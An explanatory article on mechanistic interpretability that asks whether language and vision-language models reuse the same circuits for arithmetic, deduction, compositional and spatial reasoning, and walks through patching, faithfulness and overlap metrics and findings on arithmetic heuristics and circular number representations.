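# Do foundation models reason with the same internal mechanisms across reasoning types and modalities?

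## What would it mean for different kinds of reasoning to share a mechanism?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a wide range of data and used for many tasks. The best-known kind, the language model, takes in text and predicts how it continues. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images. A single model can add two numbers, draw a conclusion from premises, combine two facts to infer a third, and tell which of two objects is on the left. It learns all these abilities in training, and they are stored somewhere in the same billions of numerical weights.

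Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out where and how a trained network computes a given behaviour. Researchers do this by measuring and altering the activity inside the network. Most of them have studied one ability at a time. The question of whether different abilities share a mechanism is vague until we define what a mechanism is and what counts as sharing one.

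### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position and leaves the rest in place, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as

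h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, Attn and MLP are the layer's two parts, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part has added its output. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) After all the layers, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything the parts have added. Researchers can therefore study parts individually by deleting one term of the sum, or replacing it with its value on a different input, and seeing how the answer changes. This is called ablation. One part's effect is harder to isolate than the sum suggests, because later parts compute from the stream and so change their own output when an earlier term is missing.

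Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" and a "value" at every position it can access. How well the query matches each key sets a weight, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. For example, in "3 + 5 =", a head at the equals sign can bring in information about the 3 and the 5 from the stream at their positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much wider one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and compresses the result. The entries of the wide vector are the MLP's neurons. As a rule of thumb, according to Barez and colleagues, attention routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns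 the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Developers typically build a VLM by adding an image encoder to a language model and training it further on tasks that mix pictures and words (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*). In a common design, the encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each, and a small network converts these vectors to the width of the residual stream. The language model then processes them much as it processes tokens. The same heads and neurons are therefore available for pictures and sentences, which makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it, since a head can be active only at image positions.

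A circuit is a small set of a model's components (attention heads, neurons or the connections between them) that can reproduce most of the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers usually define the task by a set of questions, then look for the smallest part of the network that still answers them correctly. A standard example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position. The later head uses that information to find where the current token last occurred, and raises the score of the token that followed it. For example, if "Ana Petrov" has already appeared in the text, the circuit makes "Petrov" more likely after the next "Ana".

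Heads and neurons are convenient units, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that both tend to respond to several unrelated things. For example, a single neuron may be active for pictures of cats and pictures of cars (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). Two circuits can therefore contain the same neuron for unrelated reasons.

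### Kinds of reasoning and their borders

In practice, AI researchers define a type of reasoning by the tasks they use to test it. Arithmetic reasoning covers questions such as "What is 17 + 25?" Deductive reasoning means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. For example, if every heron is a bird and no bird has fur, then no heron has fur. Compositional, or multi-step, reasoning uses the result of one step in the next. Finding the currency of the country that is home to the Louvre, for instance, involves identifying the country as France and then its currency as the euro. Spatial reasoning concerns positions and directions. If the cup is left of the plate and the plate is left of the fork, then the cup is left of the fork.

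That last example is also a two-step deduction. A model might solve it by forming something like a map of the table, or it might use no map and apply the rule that if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C. We can't tell which method it uses from the label "spatial".

Researchers draw the borders differently. Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, list eight types:

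- deductive
- causal
- compositional
- abductive (settling on the best conclusion from incomplete information)
- mathematical and arithmetic
- analogical and inductive
- geometric and spatial
- meta-reasoning, such as noticing a gap in one's own knowledge

They classify multi-hop questions like the one about the Louvre as deduction, and use "compositional" only for building complex structures out of simpler parts or taking them apart. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that its categories overlap. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) groups arithmetic, logic and computer code into a single domain of "formal reasoning", because one network in the human brain supports all three. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) uses narrower categories, dividing spatial reasoning alone into relations between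 objects, orientation, and the updating of coordinates.

Deduction, induction and abduction may not be separate processes even in humans, since cognitive scientists have traced all three to a common set of operations. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless reports that the vectors for these types in language models are nearly at right angles to one another. This shows that the types can be distinguished inside the model, but not that different mechanisms produce them.

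The choice of categories affects what a result means. If arithmetic and logic use many of the same neurons, that is sharing across types of reasoning on the eight-type list, but expected overlap within one domain on the four-domain scheme of Han and colleagues. Researchers also commonly test each type on its own benchmark. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns that the type of reasoning then changes whenever the source and look of the questions change, so a difference inside the model may be a difference in formatting.

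### A proposal to compare across the board

Hoveyda and colleagues observe that most existing studies examine one model on one reasoning task, often in one modality (the form in which information arrives, such as text or images). Their two-page conference paper reports no experiment, but it is valuable for proposing a comparison the field had not made, across types of reasoning, interpretability techniques, and modalities at once.

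The middle axis exists because techniques provide different kinds of evidence. Some only observe a model, while others intervene on it. For example, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property off a model's activations. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching, by contrast, intervenes by replacing activations with those from another input. The proposal's overview table marks vision tasks only in the rows for observational techniques, though two of the activation-patching papers it cites study multimodal models. If text findings rested mostly on intervention and image findings mostly on observation, an apparent difference between modalities could come from the techniques.

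The working hypothesis of the proposal is that "specialized, possibly modular, computational pathways" support distinct reasoning procedures. Its authors pose three research questions:

1. Can researchers identify distinct circuits for different types of reasoning, and do those circuits overlap?
2. How do the circuits differ between success and failure, especially on problems that people find easy and models do not? (The example in the paper is the ARC challenge, a set of abstract puzzles.)
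3. Does a general reasoning mechanism exist across language, vision, audio and video, and if so, can learning in one modality transfer to another?

In the same two pages, the proposal calls for "universal reasoning patterns" that hold across types, techniques and modalities. This is in tension with a hypothesis of specialised pathways, though the two are compatible on some readings. Arithmetic could have its own pathway, separate from deduction, that handles both digits and pictures. Or several separate pathways could each run the same kind of procedure. The proposal does not specify which reading is intended, and evidence for one would not support the other.

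### Four things "shared" can mean

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, separated three levels at which one can explain an information-processing machine, and illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, because the rules that shoppers expect a bill to obey (the order of the goods makes no difference, a refund cancels a purchase) are the rules of addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine does this. The register stores numbers as decimal numerals, adds the rightmost digits first and carries. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm with completely different hardware.

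Representation and algorithm share a level in this scheme, but they are separate choices. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII, and as Marr notes, the choice affects which operations are easy. Multiplication is fairly simple in the first two systems and hard in the third. Even within one numeral system, several procedures can produce the same sum.

In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) ask interpretability researchers to state which level a claim belongs to. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It locates the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, then picks the verb form" is an algorithmic claim, and "these neurons encode the subject's number" is a claim about implementation. These levels fit neural networks imperfectly because, as Ku and colleagues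 say, networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Still, the levels are distinct enough to separate four claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "shared".

A model may use the same components for two tasks. It may use the same representations, so that "five" is the same vector in both. It may run the same algorithm in different components. Or the two tasks may share only the parts that take in the question and the parts that turn a finished result into a word, with unrelated computation in between.

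In a hypothetical example, a VLM receives the question "How many altogether?" twice, once with the digits 3 and 5 and once with a picture of three dots beside five dots. It answers "8" both times. The table lists four ways this could happen.

| What the two versions share | From the digits | From the dots |
|---|---|---|
| Components only | Certain neurons act as a stored table of sums, in which 3 and 5 give 8 | The same neurons respond to how crowded the picture is, and this happens to favour 8 |
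| Representations, but not the algorithm | Vectors for "three" and "five" go into a stored table of sums | The same two vectors form, but the model counts up from five |
| The algorithm, but not the components | The model counts up from five, using one set of heads and neurons | The model counts up from five, using another set |
| Only the reading of the question and the writing of the answer | A stored table of sums does the work in between | An estimate from crowding does the work in between |

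Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these four cases, and counting shared components would be misleading. The count would show overlap in the first row, where the computations are unrelated, and little or none in the third, where they are identical step for step. It would also show overlap in the last row, but about as much would appear between either version and "What number is on that bus?", which involves no adding. A comparison therefore needs control tasks that have the same form of question and answer but require no reasoning. The four cases can also occur together. For example, the early layers may turn the dots into the same vectors as the digits, after which the same components do the same thing.

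The proposal's questions fall on different rows. Whether circuits overlap is a question about components. A "general reasoning mechanism" across modalities sounds like an algorithm. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Hoveyda and colleagues mention as closely related, is a claim about representations, namely that separately trained networks converge on one statistical model of reality.

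### Three expectations

A network must handle every sort of text with a fixed number of weights, so one can expect it to develop a general mechanism that reuses what it has learned. Sharkey and colleagues describe the idea that generalisation arises from shared computation as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. A common internal format would help, because one part of the network could write an intermediate result once and many others could use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports something like this: a small set of vectors, each tied to a word the model is disposed to produce, that many circuits appear to read and write. When these vectors were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is evidence for shared representations, but the circuits that use them for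 arithmetic and for deduction may have nothing else in common.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* also leans towards a general mechanism, but on weaker evidence. The model solved deductive, inductive and abductive tasks with 86% accuracy, but its reasoning traces matched the type a task called for only 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. However, a model could write out its reasoning in a uniform style while processing the tasks quite differently internally.

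Models might instead have a module for each broad domain, since the human brain uses distinct networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other minds and reasoning about the physical world. One explanation for the brain's separate networks is that sparse activity saves energy. That would give no reason to expect modules in a transformer, because its training does not penalise active neurons. Han and colleagues nevertheless report largely separate sets of important neurons for these four domains in six language models, and *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) finds the split between language and arithmetic in five models. Modules this broad would contradict a single mechanism for everything, but they would not support a separate pathway for each of the eight types in the proposal, since arithmetic and logic both fall within the formal reasoning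 module.

The third possibility is that models reason mostly through a large collection of narrow heuristics, which leaves little mechanism to share. A model might then use different heuristics even for two forms of the same sum. Ku and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that appears less often in text. Someone counting by a general procedure would not show this gap. But a model with a sound counting procedure could produce the same scores if its output stage were biased towards common numbers. Telling the two explanations apart requires examining the model's internals.

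These expectations are more compatible than they seem. A model could keep its intermediate results in one common format, process them in a few broad modules, and rely on shortcuts within each module.

Working out a single circuit takes so much labour that nobody can do it for everything a model does, so interpretability researchers need to know whether a finding on one task holds for the next. The same problem arises between models. Bereska and Gavves distinguish strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in every model with similar training, from weak universality, in which models reach analogous solutions but build them differently. Barez and colleagues warn that under weak universality, even a complete understanding of one model may fail to generalise to others. The same reasoning applies to tasks within one model. If deduction and arithmetic share components, a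 repair to the arithmetic circuit may also change how the model deduces, for better or worse. If they share only an algorithm, the explanation carries over, but researchers must locate the heads and neurons again for each task. Sharing also has consequences for training. The title of *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links shared circuits to generalisation across formats.

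## How is sharing between two mechanisms measured?

Most studies start by counting the components two tasks share, because components are the easiest shared feature to count. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, score every component by how much it contributes to the difference in the answers, and keep the highest-scoring components as the circuit. They then check that the circuit can do the task on its own and compare it with the circuit for another task. Their choices during this process can change the measured overlap a great deal.

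### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

A pair has a clean prompt and a contrasting (or "corrupted") prompt with the same form but a different answer. For arithmetic, the pair might be "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". Researchers often discard pairs whose prompts differ in number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

The choice of which two prompts to contrast determines which components activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Contrasting it with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while contrasting it with an Italian translation locates those that handle the language. A component that responds identically to both prompts gets no score, even if the model needs it. Two circuits can therefore differ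 simply because the researchers varied the numbers in one task and the operator in the other.

Most studies measure the model's behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the contrasting prompt. A logit is the score that the model's final matrix gives to a token. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this metric partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. But if the model usually gets a task wrong, a metric based on the right answer locates the parts that would produce that answer, which may not be the parts the model uses. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* avoids this problem by contrasting the two answers the model itself gives.

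Activation patching directly measures how much a component affects the model's answer. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and a contrasting one, inserts the component's activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Inserting contrasting activations into the clean run ("noising") shows which components are needed for the answer, while inserting clean activations into the contrasting run ("denoising") shows which are enough to restore it.

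Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose two heads supply the same fact and the model needs only one of them. Noising either head alone changes nothing, because the other still works, so both look unimportant. Denoising either head restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one disrupts the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

Activation patching requires a separate run for each component, and even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges (connections between components). Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It estimates the effect of each swap by multiplying the difference in the component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which measures how steeply the logit difference would change if that activation changed slightly. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless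 of the number of components.

The estimate fails where the gradient is flat. A small change to a neuron's activation may have no effect on the answer even though replacing the whole activation would. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, write the resulting score for a component u as

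E(u, p, p′) = | (a_{u,p′} − a_{u,p}) · (1/k) · Σ_{i=1}^{k} ∂LD(r, r′ | do(e = e′ + (i/k)(e − e′))) / ∂a_{u,p} |

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the clean prompt and r its answer, while p′ and r′ are the contrasting prompt and its answer.
- a_{u,p} and a_{u,p′} are the activations of u on the two prompts.
- LD(r, r′) is the logit of r minus the logit of r′.
- e and e′ are the input embeddings, the vectors into which the model turns the tokens of p and p′ before the first layer.
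- do(…) means that the researchers set the input by hand, here to a blend that lies i/k of the way from the contrasting prompt to the clean one.
- k is the number of blends, usually 5.
- ∂LD/∂a is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation of u.

Each component's score is an absolute value, so a component that pushes strongly towards the wrong answer also scores highly. Researchers score an edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

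Hanna and colleagues compared both gradient methods with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The integrated version's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the patching scores on every task, and the plain version's correlation was always lower. But both methods can still miss things that real patching finds. In one task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then breaks off just as John gives something to someone, and the model must supply "Mary". Circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's normal performance, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%.

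### Checking that the circuit works

Researchers average the scores over many prompts, then decide how many components to keep. Han and colleagues keep the top 0.1% of neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues keep the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

To measure faithfulness, they run the model on clean prompts but give every component outside the circuit its activation from the contrasting prompt. Hanna and colleagues rescale the result as

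faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the logit difference (or another metric) with only the circuit intact, b is the whole model's value on the clean prompt, and b′ is its value on the contrasting prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the wrong input. Scores can exceed 1, for instance when the circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer.

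The score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit for the Mary and John task, originally reported to recover 87% of the logit difference. Disabling edges instead of whole components raised the median to well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from other individual prompts, instead of an average over prompts, lowered the scores. Faithfulness scores from studies that use different methods may therefore not be comparable.

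### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure of structural overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of circuits A and B is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared components to 1 for identical circuits.

In a model with 100,000 neurons, two random circuits of 1,000 neurons each would share about 10 neurons, because each neuron in the first has a 1% chance of also being in the second. Their union would contain 1,990 neurons, so their IoU would be 10 / 1,990, or about 0.005. If the circuits instead shared 253 neurons, their union would contain 1,747 and their IoU would be 253 / 1,747, or about 0.145. Even at this low IoU, the circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, about 25 times as many as expected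 by chance.

Chance matters more for larger circuits. If each circuit held half the model's neurons, random ones would already have an IoU of 0.33. Nikankin and colleagues correct for this by drawing random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones and computing

normalised IoU = (IoU − IoU_random) / (1 − IoU_random)

This correction puts chance overlap at 0 and leaves perfect overlap at 1. In the example, it only lowers the overlap from 0.145 to about 0.141. Hanna and colleagues instead use a hypergeometric test, which gives the probability that random circuits would share at least as many components as the real ones do. In the example, random circuits would almost never share more than 25 neurons.

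Overlap above chance is only weak evidence that two circuits share a mechanism, because any two circuits can overlap well above chance through the parts that read the prompt and write the answer. Comparison with random circuits therefore cannot replace control tasks.

IoU also penalises differences in circuit size. If a circuit of 1,000 neurons lies entirely inside one of 10,000, the IoU is 0.1. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit and would give 1 here. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies models trained on protein sequences, reports both IoU and recall, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains.

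Even two circuits for the same task rarely reach an IoU near 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found average edge overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. An overlap of 0.4 between two different tasks could therefore be close to the maximum we can expect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) estimates this maximum directly by splitting one task's examples in half and comparing the circuits from the two halves.

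A comparison of two mechanisms has to use the same scoring method for both. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks with two related attribution methods. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.23, while the circuits that a single method found for different tasks averaged 0.56.

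### Testing one task with another task's circuit

Overlap counts all components equally and doesn't show what any of them do. Cross-task faithfulness tests sharing more directly by measuring how well the circuit for task B supports task A. Researchers run the model on task A's clean prompts, leave B's circuit intact, and replace every other component's activation with its activation on A's contrasting prompts. All the activations come from task A, and task B determines only which components are left intact.

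Suppose the logit difference on task A is 4.0 for the clean prompt and −2.0 for the contrasting one, and 2.5 when only B's circuit is intact. The cross-task faithfulness is

(2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75

B's circuit therefore recovers three-quarters of the difference between the two prompts. Since A's circuit also doesn't recover all of it, some researchers divide B's score by A's. If A's circuit scored 0.90, B's adjusted score would be 0.75 / 0.90, or 0.83.

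Conversely, cross-task ablation disables task B's circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. Han and colleagues run the model on a clean prompt from task A, but give the top neurons for task B the values they would have on A's contrasting prompt. They then record the drop in accuracy. A large drop means that the model needs some of those neurons for task A. The result is a double dissociation if disabling each task's circuit impairs that task but spares the other.

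The size of the drop in accuracy depends on the values that replace the neurons' activations. In one of Han and colleagues' models, giving contrasting values to neurons important for one formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by an average of 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2 points. This is because contrasting values steer the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas zeros only remove information.

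Removing any sizeable part of a network can do damage, so a drop means little without a control. Li and Subramani use two. They ablate a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks (or neurons), drawn from outside the circuit. They also compute a specificity gap,

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

where Δ(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating B's circuit. If task A loses 40 points without its own circuit and an average of 38 without another task's, the gap is 2 points. The circuit matters to task A in that case, but so does everyone else's.

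Nikankin and colleagues developed a finer test, which swaps part of one circuit for its counterpart in another. They used it on paired tasks in which the same information arrives as text or as an image. Each circuit has three parts: components at the positions of the data (D), at the positions of the question, or query (Q), and at the last position, where the model generates its answer (G). To test the middle part, they compute

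½ [ F(D_text ∪ Q_image ∪ G_text, text task) + F(D_image ∪ Q_text ∪ G_image, image task) ]

where F(c, T) is the faithfulness of circuit c on task T. They then rescale the result so that 0 is the score with a random part of the same size and 1 is the score of the original circuit. A result near 1 means that the two parts are functionally equivalent, even if they have few members in common. At the query positions, the two circuits shared only 12% of their components on average, yet the parts were largely interchangeable.

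As with cross-task faithfulness, the swap changes only which components stay intact. The image circuit's query components must therefore already be useful on text prompts, even if many of them scored too low on those prompts to enter the text circuit. This is good evidence of redundancy within the model, but weaker evidence that the two sets of components follow the same steps, because different computations can produce the same intermediate result.

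### Why the measures disagree

Overlap and cross-task faithfulness usually rise together. Across the task pairs that Hanna and colleagues tested, overlap of heads and MLPs had a correlation of 0.86 with cross-task faithfulness. But much of that correlation comes from pairs with very high or very low overlap, and overlap predicted little for the pairs in between. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had an IoU of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. IoU cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. The difference probably arises because the category circuit is much larger.

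A few edges can also matter far more than the rest. For example, the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP is often essential, and a circuit without it may fail no matter how many other edges it shares. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* suggests that a small set of high-impact edges supports several tasks. This would explain why some circuits with little overlap still support each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues propose weighting each edge by its importance when comparing circuits, which would require researchers to publish their edge scores.

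Redundancy can produce the same mismatch. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the case in which two circuits with little overlap are both faithful on one task. If the search returns one of them for task A and the other for task B, the overlap will be low even though either circuit would serve both tasks. Ablation can also mislead, because other components may take over from the ones researchers remove. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when a main head fails, and cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which would make the main head appear less than a third as important as it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites further evidence of interchangeable pathways, including several in Llama-2 7B that write the answer at the same time.

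Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, then repeated the search on what remained. In all four models, the best new circuits had a faithfulness near zero. A more diffuse backup could still exist, since the search targeted compact circuits.

Small denominators can also inflate faithfulness scores. If the clean and contrasting prompts give logit differences of 0.3 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.2, and a stray change of 0.1 moves the score by 0.5. In the worked example, where the denominator is 6, the same change would move the score by less than 0.02.

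Dividing by the score of a task's own circuit can create the same problem. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* includes a task in which the model must say which part of an expression like "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the task's own circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.51. Eight of the nine circuits from other tasks scored between 0.40 and 0.45, which is probably close to a floor that almost any circuit reaches. One of them, a circuit for naming categories ("roses, and other …"), scored 0.41, and dividing that by 0.51 gives 0.80, which looks like substantial sharing between vocabulary and arithmetic. The metric also covered only the first token of the answer, the "2" of "2 * 5". When the researchers scored the whole answer in another model, most of the language circuits did worse.

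### Circuit size, unit and position

Larger circuits overlap more, and chance explains only part of the increase. When Han and colleagues widened their circuits from the top 0.05% of neurons to the top 5%, the average overlap (IoU) between tasks from different domains rose from 2.4% to 10.2%. Random circuits of the larger size would overlap by only about 2.6%. The overlap within domains barely changed, so the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 5.4 to 1.4. So the most important neurons are fairly specific to a domain, while many less important ones contribute to several. A study could report either strong separation or considerable sharing in the same model, depending on what percentage of neurons it includes in each circuit.

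A fixed cut-off also gives simple tasks more components than they need. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, circuits for spelling out an expression in words supported calculation fairly well when they contained the top 2.5% of edges. They supported it less well when the researchers kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. Repeating an analysis at several circuit sizes shows whether its conclusion depends on the cut-off.

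The unit of analysis can matter even more. When Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the average specificity gap was 0.7 points, so ablating another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as ablating its own. With individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons and still count as sharing the block. Li and Subramani also extracted a neuron circuit for each example, and the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each circuit. Because examples of the same task overlap so little, low overlap between two tasks is weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms.

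Measured overlap is lower for edges than for the components they connect, because two tasks can use the same head but send its output to different places. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, even unrelated tasks had an IoU of at least 0.25 for heads and MLPs, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges. In studies that include both neurons and heads, the neurons would dominate a combined count because there are far more of them, so Nikankin and colleagues compute the IoU for each separately and average the two.

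Researchers must also decide whether an attention head acting at two different token positions counts as one component or two. Nikankin and colleagues count it as two, which lets them separate the components that read the data from those that produce the answer. They then need to match positions between the text and image prompts. The words of a question are easy to match, but no single image patch corresponds to the word "banana", so they ignore position when comparing the components that read the data.

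Han and colleagues score neurons only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. This makes prompts of any length comparable, but it misses what neurons do at earlier tokens, such as reading the operands of a sum. Counting a component separately at each position can instead hide similarities. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* compared two ways of telling a model what is in a box, by describing the contents or by stating that someone put an object there. Both circuits had a group of heads that linked objects to boxes, but the two groups contained mostly different heads and acted at different token positions.

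## What happens inside a language model when it calculates, deduces or combines facts?

Arithmetic is the best understood of the three, because sums are easy to vary and each has one right answer. For deduction, researchers have mostly identified attention heads, and for combining facts, they have studied a few questions closely. Mechanisms compared across these studies can look different simply because researchers examined different parts of the model.

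### How numbers become an answer

Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model from Meta, reads "226 − 68 =" as four tokens and represents "158" as one. It must therefore produce the whole answer in a single pass through its 32 layers, with no written working. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) applied activation patching to each attention head and MLP to find the components responsible, using contrasting sums such as "21 + 17 =".

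The first MLP processes the numbers and the operator at their own positions. A few attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign, each from a single position. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at the equals sign produce the answer. A probe could read the answer accurately only at that position and only from about that layer. Stolfo and colleagues had traced a similar route in 2023 but did not explain how the MLPs turn two numbers into a result.

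This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance when every other component was fixed at its average over arithmetic prompts. Those averages preserve whatever the prompts have in common, so the circuit may leave out components that only detect that a prompt is arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues then found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result has a certain digit pattern, or when the two numbers are identical. Each neuron raises the score of "158" only slightly, but the combined effect of the active neurons is largest for that token. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics",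 and they could match 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule.

They tested the account by disabling all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. It did not fall further partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. Disabling neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same sum did much more damage than disabling equally many neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The model's mistakes also fit the account. On sums it got wrong, the applicable neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost than on sums it got right, even though there were more of them on average.

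### Numbers as positions on circles

Other research has found that language models represent numbers partly through circles, called periodic or Fourier features. On a circle like a clock face with ten hours, 2, 12 and 22 share a position, so the position gives a number's last digit. A circle with two hours shows whether the number is odd or even.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, showed how Llama 3.1 8B uses these circles to add. To answer one of their test questions, "What month is six months after August?", the model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Although models represent the months on a circle of twelve, this model doesn't find the answer by moving six places around it.

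To establish this, the researchers found a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the result, and swapped the activity along them between prompts. Inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Inserting the result from the August question into an addition prompt made it answer "14". This second swap gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model often had the right sum even when it named the wrong month.

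For ordinary addition, the researchers found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A sum's angle on each circle is 360° × sum / period, ignoring full turns. The table uses 18 + 4 = 22 as an example.

| Period | Angle for 22 | Remainder | Sums from 0 to 99 still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32, … 92 |
| 10 | 72° | 2 | The same ten numbers |
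| 20 | 36° | 2 | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 158.4° | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 79.2° | 22 | 22 |

The circle of period 100 could in principle identify the sum on its own, but 22 and 23 are only 3.6° apart on it. Circles with shorter periods separate neighbouring numbers more clearly. When the researchers disabled two neurons that track parity, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The table may also explain the answers that were 100 too high, since 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles.

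The model does much of this work with 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 take one reading from each input. Multiplication is useful here because of the identity

cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = cos(x + y)

If x and y are the angles of the two inputs, adding and subtracting products of their sines and cosines can give the angle of the sum, x + y. In practice, several neurons together do this calculation for each period. Each neuron contributes a small arrow, and the arrows add up to one that points towards the right position.

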